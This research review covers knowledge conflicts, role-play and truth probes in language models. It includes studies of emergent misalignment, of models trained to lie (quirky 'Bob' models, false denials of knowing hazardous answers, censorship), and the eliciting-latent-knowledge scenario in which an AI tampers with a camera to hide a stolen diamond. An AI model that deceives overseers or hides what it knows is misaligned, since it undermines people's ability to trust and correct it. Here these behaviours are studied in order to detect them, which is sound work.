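Some documents in *ConflictBank* disagree only because they describe different years or different people with the same name. Adding the year or a description of the person to the question reduced Llama-3-70B's rate of sticking to its learned answer from 67.5% to 8.3%. So a model can select the right document when the question contains a detail that identifies it. An author's name is another such detail, so "according to B" should work similarly when B's biography is in the prompt.

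### Does the model tell the reader?

When documents conflict, the best response is often to say so. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, proposed that a model should notice the conflict, locate the passage that causes it, and give a separate answer for each side so that users can decide for themselves.

Researchers tested GPT-3.5 on conflicts between a passage and its own memory. When asked directly whether a false passage conflicted with its memory, it answered yes only 14% of the time. Instructions to go through the passage sentence by sentence raised this to 73%. When asked for one answer from the passage and another from memory, the model got both right 3% of the time with a plain prompt and 57% with the best instructions.

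Models also tend to choose one document's answer when they have no reason to prefer it. *Whose Facts Win?* added the option "Can't be answered" in a variant of its experiment. That option is correct when two conflicting tables are equally plausible and neither names a source, but eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%.

Conflicting arguments in the prompt can make a model more willing to take a position. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) asked nine models to choose a position on 107 contested issues, with and without arguments in the prompt. Without arguments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83% of the time. Adding arguments of any kind, including equal numbers for each side, made refusals on such topics much rarer.

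Models may have information about conflicts that they don't report. For ContextConflict, researchers trained probes to distinguish prompts with conflicting documents from similar prompts with consistent ones. For most types of conflict, the probes scored above 0.85 in the middle to late layers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Temporal and ambiguity conflicts were detectable in earlier layers than other types, probably because dates and names make them easy to spot. But the scores for accuracy and balance don't show whether a model mentioned the conflict. Showing that models detect conflicts without reporting them would require comparing the probe's output for each prompt with the model's response.

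### Answers that name their sources

An attributed answer gives each claim along with its source. Asked who played Warden Hodges in the British sitcom *Dad's Army*, for example, a model might answer Bill Pertwee according to Document 1 and Martin Savage according to Document 2. Shaier, Kobren and Ogren (2024), in *Adaptive Question Answering*, tested five models from the Llama 2 period on such questions. With a plain prompt, the best model gave both answers only 4.3% of the time. None of the models cited a document, but the prompt hadn't asked for citations. Finetuning helped, as did worked examples that pointed out the conflict, but the models still did badly when there were many irrelevant documents.

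Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, developed a way to measure whether a longer response acknowledges conflicts. A language model first splits the response into individual claims. It then compares every claim with every document and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. There are two scores, and lower is better for both:

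- ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts.
- ConflictScore-Ratio is the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that either support or contradict the claim, averaged over all the claims.

The response "She was born in Tokyo" contains one claim, which biography A supports and biography B contradicts, so the response scores 1 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second. The response "Her biographers disagree about whether she was born in Tokyo or Toronto" should score 0 on both, because each biography supports part of it and neither contradicts it.

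Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B write three-paragraph reports on 100 contested topics from web pages that disagreed. They compared a plain prompt, one that asked for caution and balance, and a detailed one that also told the model to attribute information and point out conflicts.

| ConflictScore-Count | Plain prompt | Balanced | Detailed, with attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
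| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half of the claims in every condition had documents on both sides. Asking for balance helped slightly, but also asking for attribution made Qwen's score worse than it was with the plain prompt.

The models may still have attributed some claims to their sources. Suppose a report attributes Tokyo to biography A and Toronto to biography B. If the scoring model splits this into "she was born in Tokyo" and "she was born in Toronto", one biography supports each claim and the other contradicts it, so the sentence scores 1 and 0.5, the same as a report that ignores B. Liu and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with the detailed prompt. A score designed to measure attribution would keep "according to A" in the claim and check whether the claim really appears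 in A.

The labels are more useful as feedback. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the researchers told models which of their claims had conflicting evidence and had them answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the prompt only asked it to pay attention to the evidence. Where the method had detected a conflict, Gemini corrected 74% of its wrong answers and changed 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 37% and 4%.

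One of the spoiled answers was about whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. The model had correctly answered that only importing and selling gum are illegal. After the feedback, it changed its answer because four documents stated that chewing gum was illegal too. The method gives every document equal weight, so it can't distinguish four independent reports from four websites repeating the same mistake.

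## Does a model that plays a character come to believe what the character says?

A user can ask the model to answer as biographer B instead of pasting B's work into the prompt. The model will then state in the first person that the woman was born in Toronto. Playing B may leave the model's internal representation of that claim unchanged, or it may make the representation more like those of true statements. The model answers "Toronto" in both cases, so researchers have to study its activations, or challenge the answer and see whether the model retracts it.

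### Fifteen characters with outdated beliefs

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses historical characters, whose mistaken beliefs are fairly well known. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light waves travel through the luminiferous aether, a substance that doesn't exist. The characters are ten real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

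For each character, such as Darwin, the researchers had Claude write 120 false statements that the character would have accepted and 120 on similar topics that he or she would have rejected. Both sets are false, so the model should represent them alike if playing a character doesn't change what it represents as true. If playing Darwin does change this, the model's representations of the accepted statements should move towards those of true statements, and its representations of the rejected ones should not.

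To measure this, the researchers trained a linear probe on 1,600 simple true and false statements. They then rescaled its raw score *s*:

calibrated score = (*s* − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

The average false statement therefore scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

They also adapted two of the belief-depth tests Slocum and colleagues used on implanted facts. In one, they wrote the false claim into the model's previous reply, told the model that many experts disagree, and counted how often it stood by the claim. In the other, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depends on the claim.

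The lightest way to induce a character was a prompt describing who the character was and what people knew at the time. Another prompt contained up to 32 biographical questions and answers without naming the character. The researchers also finetuned models on 300 answers written in character. The most thorough method, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit the description over its usual answers, then finetunes it on the character's reflections about itself.

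The models took on the roles convincingly. Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time with the descriptive prompt and 98.4% of the time after finetuning, so failed role-play can't explain a small shift in the probe.

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which a model finetuned to write insecure code began to claim, for example, that AI should enslave humans. Sturgeon and colleagues instead used models finetuned on bad medical advice. These models had no character to play, so the researchers tested them on other kinds of falsehoods, including Holocaust denial and praise for Stalin.

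### How far each method goes

The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Shift in the probe's score | False claims defended | Follow-up answers that fit the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on in-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Finetuning a model to answer in character hardly changed what it represented as true. False statements that the character would have accepted ended at 0.43 on the calibrated scale, compared with 0.86 for true ones. When challenged, the model often withdrew the false claim while still speaking as the character. Darwin's prompt described a modest man who admits uncertainty, but modesty doesn't explain why the finetuned models gave up most of the false claims, because they defended 64.9% of the true statements their characters would have accepted.

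Character training also made Llama deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did, which suggests that its worldview changed as well as its manner. The exact size of the internal shift is too uncertain to rely on. Elsewhere in the paper, 0.124 is the gap between accepted and rejected falsehoods at layer 30, while the figure for emergent misalignment comes from layer 56. At layer 56, the character-trained model's gap is 0.201 with a probe retrained on that model and about 0.04 with the original probe. It is 0.39 if the original probe keeps its direction but has its scale recalibrated. All of these gaps are positive, so there probably was a shift.

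The figures for emergent misalignment also measure different things. The shift of 0.28 is an average over the two kinds of statement that moved most, denials of historical atrocities and endorsements of the people responsible. Ordinary factual falsehoods moved by only 0.01. The 56% covers all 13 kinds of statement in the test, including claims like "Paris is the capital city of Germany", which the model also defended at high rates. Much of the 56% may therefore reflect a general tendency to stand by earlier statements, but this can't explain all of it, because the same model stood by only 35% of its true statements.

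The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between role-play and emergent misalignment. The researchers finetuned two copies of Llama on 7,049 examples each. The one trained to play Ada Lovelace defended 3.3% of her false beliefs, while the one trained to give bad medical advice defended 45.8% of its false claims.

### A trace of the character's view

Even the lighter methods had some effect. Before any role-play, the probe scored accepted and rejected falsehoods about the same. Afterwards, it scored the accepted ones higher, though mostly because the other scores fell. The table shows the average changes at layer 30 of Llama, in the probe's raw units.

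| Statements | Change with a character prompt | Change after finetuning in character |
|---|---|---|
| Simple truths from any era | −2.38 | −2.55 |
| True, and the character would accept them | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| False, and the character would reject them | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| False, but the character would accept them | −0.91 | −0.07 |

A change in the format of a prompt can shift all the scores at once, so the general fall probably doesn't mean that the model became less confident in every claim. But the scores for the character's own errors fell least. The model playing Darwin didn't represent the aether as real, but its information about what Darwin would accept seems to have slightly affected how it represented the claim.

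Most of that information is stored separately from truth. The researchers trained another probe to distinguish accepted from rejected falsehoods, and it was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. This is roughly what a model would need in order to track sources, with one direction for whether a claim is true and another for whether a certain kind of speaker would make it. (Claude wrote the two sets of statements from different instructions, so the probe may also have picked up differences in how they sound.)

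The trace may reflect the past in general more than one person. With 32 facts from the right character's life in the prompt, the gap between accepted and rejected falsehoods in Llama was 0.88. With facts drawn at random from the other 14 characters' lives, it was 0.67, and with neutral facts about topics such as Antarctica, it was 0.33. In Qwen 3 8B, however, only the right character's facts produced a positive gap.

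### Conversations that turn the probe around

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a far larger effect without any finetuning. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions and applied a factuality probe to the word "Yes" or "No" in its reply. For each question, they scored both possible replies and then added up the differences:

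margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)]

The margin is positive when the probe puts the factual answers on the factual side, and negative when the factual and nonfactual answers have switched sides.

The researchers first told the model in the prompt that it was opposite day. After a few exchanges with reversed answers, the margin became negative. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one, so they retrained it on questions asked both normally and on opposite day. It then had to identify the factual answer in both cases.

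They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, even with the improved probe. The accuracy of Gemma's answers also fell, from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

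The change was easy to reverse, though it was large enough to look like a change of belief. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the representations swung back and forth as the speakers took turns. After the chakra conversation, one more exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies undid much of the change, though the margin stayed below zero. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model's representations follow the role it is playing, and prefer this description to one in terms of beliefs.

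Their results with stories support this. The representations hardly changed after a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the prompt presented as something the model had written on request. A story about a language model becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect, but still a much smaller one than the conversations had. So the representations change much only when the model is continuing the words of a speaker who makes the strange claim, not when it is just reading or writing about it.

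### A statement's score depends on the text before it

Less dramatic changes of context also change the outputs of truth probes. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2 and OLMo models, which are now old, by placing a conclusion after premises that supported or contradicted it. In one example, the premises state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter, and the conclusion places the city's shortest period of daylight in either December or June.

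The average probability of being true that one probe on Llama-2-7B assigned to a conclusion rose from 0.50 to 0.78 after supporting premises and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones. Relevant premises are evidence, so they should change the probability, but unrelated premises and premises made of random characters changed it by about as much. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved the effect of these irrelevant premises.

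Schouten and colleagues also compared premises labeled correct in the prompt with premises labeled incorrect. A model could rely on these labels or on its own assessment of each premise. In the later layers of OLMo, the version trained to follow instructions relied more on the labels. That might help explain why a chatbot's representations follow claims already made in the conversation, although the experiment used isolated premises, not dialogue.

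The researchers then moved the activations of the premises in Llama-2-13B along the truth direction towards "false". The probabilities for conclusions that followed from those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points. The direction therefore helps carry a judgement from one sentence to the next, and isn't just a by-product that the probe detects.

### Why role-play looks shallow in one study and deep in another

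The most obvious difference is in the statements tested. In the conversations about chakras and consciousness, only questions about the topic changed sides. Sturgeon and colleagues' character prompts described Darwin but didn't discuss the aether, so most of the statements they tested were closer to the general questions that stayed stable in Gemma. If a model playing Darwin defended the aether for several turns, the probe might well give a different result.

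The content of the context probably matters more than its length. An opposite-day conversation reversed the probe's output within three exchanges, while 32 biographical questions and answers left Llama's truth representation largely intact. Those answers identified the speaker but did not assert the false claims.

Another difference is who makes the statement. Lampinen and colleagues put it in the model's reply, while Sturgeon and colleagues put it in a user's message. If representations follow the current speaker, those read from a user's message would be a poor measure of the character's view. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their scoring with the statement in the model's reply, so this difference can't explain much of the disagreement.

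It also matters whether the weights have changed. The chakra conversation can't affect the next user, whereas emergent misalignment persists even when the prompt contains none of the bad medical advice. In this sense, the 0.28 shift from emergent misalignment is a better candidate for a change in belief than the much larger reversal in Gemma. *Story Imprinting* (2026) also suggests that changing the weights matters. Finetuning on third-person stories about human characters can transfer their traits to the assistant, whereas putting stories in Gemma's prompt had little effect. However, those results concern character traits, and a model could adopt a character's manner without adopting the character's factual beliefs.

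It is still unclear what the probes detect. A probe that detects plausibility would give higher scores to claims that a model has become more likely to generate, which might explain part of the shift in misaligned models. If a probe instead detects what the current text supports, its scores would reverse in a long conversation about chakras and stay stable on questions about sound. This explanation fits Lampinen and colleagues' results better than the explanation that the probe detects truth.

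The models' behaviour gives some reason to trust the probes. Models finetuned to play characters defended about 7% of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. But the score didn't predict which claims the emergently misaligned model would defend, once the researchers compared claims of the same kind.

A model finetuned to play Darwin therefore meets only part of the operational definition of belief. It answers as if his false claims were true and sometimes reasons from them, but it mostly gives them up when challenged and doesn't represent them the way it represents true statements. At the end of the chakra conversation, Gemma answers as if the claims made there were true and represents them as factual, but nobody tested whether it would reason from them, and a single self-critical exchange weakened them.

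### Which character is answering?

The persona selection model, which treats a chatbot as one of many characters a language model can play, gives one account of why these methods differ. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining gives a model a probability distribution over personas and that later training updates it. If the model learns to give reply *y* to prompt *x*, then by Bayes' rule:

P(persona | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(persona) × P(*y* | *x*, persona)

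Personas that would probably have given that reply become more likely, and the others become less likely. The text of a conversation then narrows the distribution further. This is close to the mixture formula for the two biographers, with personas in place of sources, except that training changes how likely each persona is even before a prompt arrives.

This accounts well for shallow role-play. A prompt that names Darwin selects a character the model can already imitate without revising any facts. The finetuned models also had a prompt naming the character, so their training was mostly evidence about how Darwin talks rather than about the Assistant, the persona that answers by default. The argument between two chatbots also fits, because a new speaker takes over with each turn.

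On this view, emergent misalignment is different because the training changes the Assistant itself. Someone who puts security holes in code without being asked is more likely than most people to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so training on insecure code makes such personas more probable. Marks and colleagues note that training on the same code doesn't cause broad misalignment if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, presumably because a helpful assistant would also have written it. They also cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, stating that the United States has 38 states. The training changed what the model asserts about the world, even though the training data contained nothing about the number of states.

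Models' activations provide some evidence for a default character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) averages the activations for each of many roles and finds that a single direction separates the usual Assistant from the other roles. A useful next test would be whether Gemma moved away from the Assistant along such a direction during the chakra conversation, and whether its factuality margin fell at the same time.

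The persona account doesn't predict what a truth probe should find when a character is wrong. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character claims that water boils at 50°C. The author may know this is false and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it too. In Sturgeon and colleagues' role-play experiments, the probe's readings mostly seem to match the author's view, while in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations they match the character's. Both results are compatible with the model playing a role.

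Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against explaining emergent misalignment as a general evil persona. They measured how far each test prompt was from the harmful training data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the finetuned model's reply tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they prompted ordinary models to be evil, the correlation showed no consistent pattern, ranging from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models.

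This is good evidence that the finetuned models hadn't become evil in every context. It is weaker evidence against the persona selection model, which allows the persona to vary with the context. A question that resembles the training data could bring out the harmful persona more strongly. But an account that allows this much variation makes fewer firm predictions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause of such broad generalisation as contested.

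### Misaligned without being convinced

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that the models that believed their false training data most were the least misaligned. If emergent misalignment came mainly from believing false things, those models should have been the most misaligned.

They finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on answers that gave a false outcome for one recent event, and repeated this for 12 different facts. In one version, they generated the answers by instructing the model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. In the other, they described a world in which the false outcome had really happened and had consequences. They removed these instructions before training, so the finetuned model was trained only on questions and answers.

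Both versions taught the model to assert the false outcome. The researchers used a truth probe to measure how strongly the model still favoured the true one. Among models trained on the instructed answers, those that favoured the true outcome more strongly tended to give more misaligned replies to unrelated questions (a correlation of 0.96, excluding one outlier about Pluto). For 11 of the 12 facts, training on answers from a coherent imagined world caused less misalignment than training on the instructed answers. It also usually left the model representing the false outcome as truer than the true one.

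The persona selection model suggests an explanation. Someone who says something false is lying if they know the truth and only mistaken if they believe it, so training a model to say what it represents as false would make dishonest personas more probable. This explanation fits less well with the researchers' finding that both sets of training answers looked about equally bad when scored along directions for traits such as dishonesty and manipulativeness. The study also used only twelve facts, and the two ways of writing the answers may differ in other important respects.

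These results don't contradict the shift Sturgeon and colleagues found, because the two teams scored different claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues scored the falsehoods the model had learned to assert, while Sturgeon and colleagues scored falsehoods about atrocities that weren't in the medical training data, but not the bad medical advice itself. A model could learn to give medical advice that it still represents as false, and as a side effect come to represent Holocaust denial as closer to the truth. To test this, an experimenter would have to score both kinds of claim in the same model.

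## Do methods for reading a model's own belief find it, or someone else's?

The truth probes in the role-play experiments learned from statements that people had labelled true or false. Such a probe may detect whether a statement is true, or whether people would say it is true. The two match on well-known facts, so the probe's accuracy on those facts can't show which one it detects. They differ where people are mistaken or don't know the answer, which is where reading the model's own belief would be most useful.

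### What the model knows and what a person would think

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault and chooses its actions by predicting what the security camera will show afterwards. Some actions would leave the camera showing a diamond that is no longer there. A model that predicts this picture correctly must have some information about the tampering, and eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the model to report it.

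The obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra part of the model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about it. People can train the reporter on simple situations where they are sure what happened, and hope it also answers honestly about complicated ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from watching the video.

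In the training situations the person's conclusion is right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports that it is safe. More training questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two reporters agree on every question that people can answer reliably. If the labellers make mistakes, training even favours the simulator, which reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing in this method rules out the simulator, not that training would produce it.

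A human simulator answers with the belief of one source, the person who wrote the labels. If everyone who labelled the training answers had relied on author A's biographies, a reporter could learn to give A's version of anyone's life and get a perfect score, even if the model represented B's version as true.

### Looking for truth without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this in 2022 by using no labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They hoped few other properties inside a model would follow this pattern.

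CCS takes a set of yes/no questions and writes out each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The model reads both texts, and the researchers record its activations. They rescale the activations separately for the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. They then train a linear probe that gives each text a probability *p* of being true, and choose the probe that minimises this loss, summed over all the questions:

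loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))]²

The first term penalises inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalises low confidence, because otherwise a probe could be perfectly consistent by outputting 0.5 every time. The table shows the loss for four possible probes on the question "Was she born in Tokyo?"

| What the probe detects | *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | Inconsistency | Lack of confidence | Loss |
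|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's claim (Tokyo) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B's claim (Toronto) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Anything that sounds plausible | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The loss rules out the last two probes but can't distinguish A's claim from B's, or either from the truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions, however irrelevant. Let *h* be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and take a probe with *p*(yes) = *h* and *p*(no) = 1 − *h*. The first term is [*h* − *h*]² = 0, and the second is 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe that tracks A's opinion has this form, because if "Yes" agrees with A, "No" disagrees with A.

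The proof shows that such probes have the lowest possible loss, not that a linear probe could express all of them or that training would find them. In practice, what a probe finds depends on which properties are most prominent in the activations. Even when a CCS probe finds truth, the method doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", because swapping the ends leaves the probabilities just as consistent. Researchers choose the direction that gives more right answers, which requires a little outside information.

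### Alice and the film reviews

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which properties CCS finds in real models, mainly the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The model read film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review was positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, CCS was good at identifying which statement was right. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance. Many of the 50 probes they trained, which differed only in their random starting values, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

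Their next experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review, it stated that Alice thought it was positive or negative, again at random, and then asked what the model thought. The CCS probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but poorly predicted the sentiment of the reviews themselves. Two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data did the same. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. PCA does not use the consistency condition, yet it agreed with CCS more often than their accuracies alone would explain, so the condition may contribute little to what CCS finds.

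A probe trained with the right labels still worked well, so the model still contained information about the reviews. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, where Alice had to repeat her opinion several times to produce a similarly clear result.

These probes may not have found a representation of Alice's belief. Each prompt contained "positive" or "negative" twice, once for Alice's opinion and once for the answer. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could succeed by detecting whether the two words matched. The experiment clearly shows that CCS can miss the truth, but what it finds instead is less clear.

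Another experiment avoids this problem by never stating Alice's opinion of the text in question. The model had to choose the topic of a short text after seeing examples in which Alice always gave the wrong answer for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes were accurate on other topics, so the method hadn't failed altogether. The other two methods mostly gave the right topic even for companies.

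### Removing what the two versions share

A possible remedy uses the fact that Alice's opinion appears in both versions of a prompt. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) average the activations of the two versions. The average keeps what the versions share, such as "Banana" or Alice's view, and should cancel what differs, including which one is true. The researchers then cluster similar prompts by these averages and rescale the activations within each cluster separately. Ideally, the "Alice thinks it's positive" and "Alice thinks it's negative" prompts fall into different clusters, and the rescaling removes the difference between them before CCS begins.

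The table gives average accuracies for Mistral-7B. The last two rows come from a dataset with many claims based on common misconceptions.

| Prompt | CCS | CCS with clustering | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review and a random word | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Review and Alice's opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Misconceptions, plain question | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Misconceptions, answered by a careful professor | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

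Clustering helped a lot with both distractions, although the labelled probes still did better. With the PCA method, however, clustering only raised the result for Alice's opinion from 0.68 to 0.69.

Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion distracted the probes less than the earlier results suggested. In Mistral-7B, most of the standard CCS probes were at chance on the reviews, but only a few had picked up her opinion. It distracted the probes more often in other models, though still less than in Chinchilla. The experiment about companies, which was the best evidence that CCS can find a simulated person's unstated belief, did not replicate in any of the three models they tried. In those models, CCS identified the topics accurately with or without clustering. The difference in models may explain the failure, but for now the evidence for the original result comes mainly from Chinchilla.

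Clustering made no difference to the misconceptions. CCS was ten points more accurate when the prompt attributed the answers to a professor who avoids common myths. Perhaps the professor's knowledge is closer to the truth than what the plain question brings out, but the method can't determine which of the two is the model's own. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have solved it. The labelled probe scored 0.81 with both prompts, so the information was equally available, and the prompt may have affected only how prominent it was.

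### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

To test whether a probe can find what a model knows while the model outputs something else, researchers need a model that gives false answers to questions it could answer correctly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In one of the 12 datasets, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he approves of 23 + 41 = 74 and rejects 64. They trained a quirky model for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets, 96 in all.

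The researchers trained linear probes to predict the right answer on Alice's prompts, then applied them to Bob's. This recreates the problem with the two reporters. In Alice's prompts, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to predict either one. If it learned to predict the model's answer, it would fail on Bob's prompts.

Mallen and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap between Bob and Alice a probe recovered:

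gap recovered = (probe's score − Bob's score) / (Alice's score − Bob's score)

A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random true item above a random false one. On a scale where 0% means a probe follows Bob's answers and 100% means it scores as well as a probe for the truth in Alice's prompts, the best method reached 89%. So the probes mostly found the right answer even while the model was giving Bob's. They worked best in the middle layers and became less predictable in later ones.

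In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates cases where people can check the answers to easy questions but need the probe for hard ones.

| Probe | Training data | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on "true"/"false" pairs | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
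| Logistic regression on single prompts | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 68% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions, no labels | 54% |
| CCS | All questions, no labels | 15% |

The labels helped because they rule out prominent properties that have nothing to do with the answer. A probe that detected "Banana" would get half of the labels wrong, but the CCS loss would not penalize it. The last row, which uses CCS on every available question as its inventors intended, did worst. Once Bob's questions are in the training data, the truth and the current character's answer are separate properties that both satisfy the loss, and the character's answer may often be more prominent.

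Supervised probes therefore need only correct answers to questions that people can check, from situations in which the model is answering truthfully, and no labels for lies or hard questions. But these labels can't rule out a human simulator, because they come from cases in which the truth and human opinion agree. The 89% is evidence that probes tend to find truth rather than the model's next answer. The experiment didn't test whether they would find truth rather than what people believe, since nobody in it held a mistaken belief that the labels shared.

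The models also suited these methods. The extra training changed their weights only slightly, so whatever they used to compute right answers probably survived. Bob's errors also followed simple rules. In one dataset, about whether one sentence implies another, his answer depended only on whether the second sentence contained a word like "not" or "never".

### Knowing an answer and denying it

A model can also mislead people by claiming not to know something. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studies cases of this from a benchmark of lies that models produced themselves. In these cases, the prompt pressures a model into denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question it can answer. The lie "I do not know the answer" uses the same words as an honest denial, so a detector can tell them apart only by reading something about the model's knowledge.

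The researchers tried two kinds of direction in the activations. A persona direction is the average activation while the model plays deceptive characters minus the average while it plays honest ones. The knowledge direction comes from comparing 60 questions the model could answer with 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denial into the model's reply after every question, so the wording of the reply couldn't distinguish the two groups.

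The persona directions mostly responded to wording. One, built from characters who pretend to be ignorant, flagged 88% of Llama-3.3-70B's lies, but it also flagged 95% of the model's honest denials and none of its honest claims to know. The next table compares only lies and honest denials with matching words. A score of 0.5 is chance, and the last column gives the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

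| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Top random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction clearly beat random directions in two models, narrowly beat them in a third, and didn't beat them in Gemma, though the Gemma test had only 34 lies. These results are consistent with the direction detecting what the model knows, but it could instead be detecting a difference in subject matter, because the lies and the honest denials were replies to different questions. An ordinary supervised probe did about as well on Llama (0.779). The direction did badly in some other settings. In models finetuned to conceal a user's gender, it narrowly beat random directions in Llama (0.861 against 0.824) but scored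 below chance in Mistral (0.440).

Even a perfect knowledge direction would show only that the model has an answer. If the model said "I don't know" when asked where the novelist was born, the direction might show that this was a lie, but not whether the model would have answered Tokyo or Toronto.

Al Zami and colleagues also tested a combination of the two directions on a task based on a public lie-detection competition, where it would have placed 16th out of 30. The top entries used more direct methods, such as having the suspect model judge its own transcript.

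### Models that learned to censor

Asking the model to judge itself also works on a more natural kind of falsehood. Chinese developers train their models to censor some political topics, so the models often refuse questions about them or answer falsely. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. It checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model. The Qwen models sometimes answered correctly, so they had at least some of the information.

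When the researchers asked a censored model to classify its own responses as true or false, it did almost as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and took less compute to run. These results are hard to explain if the models had learned only the official version.

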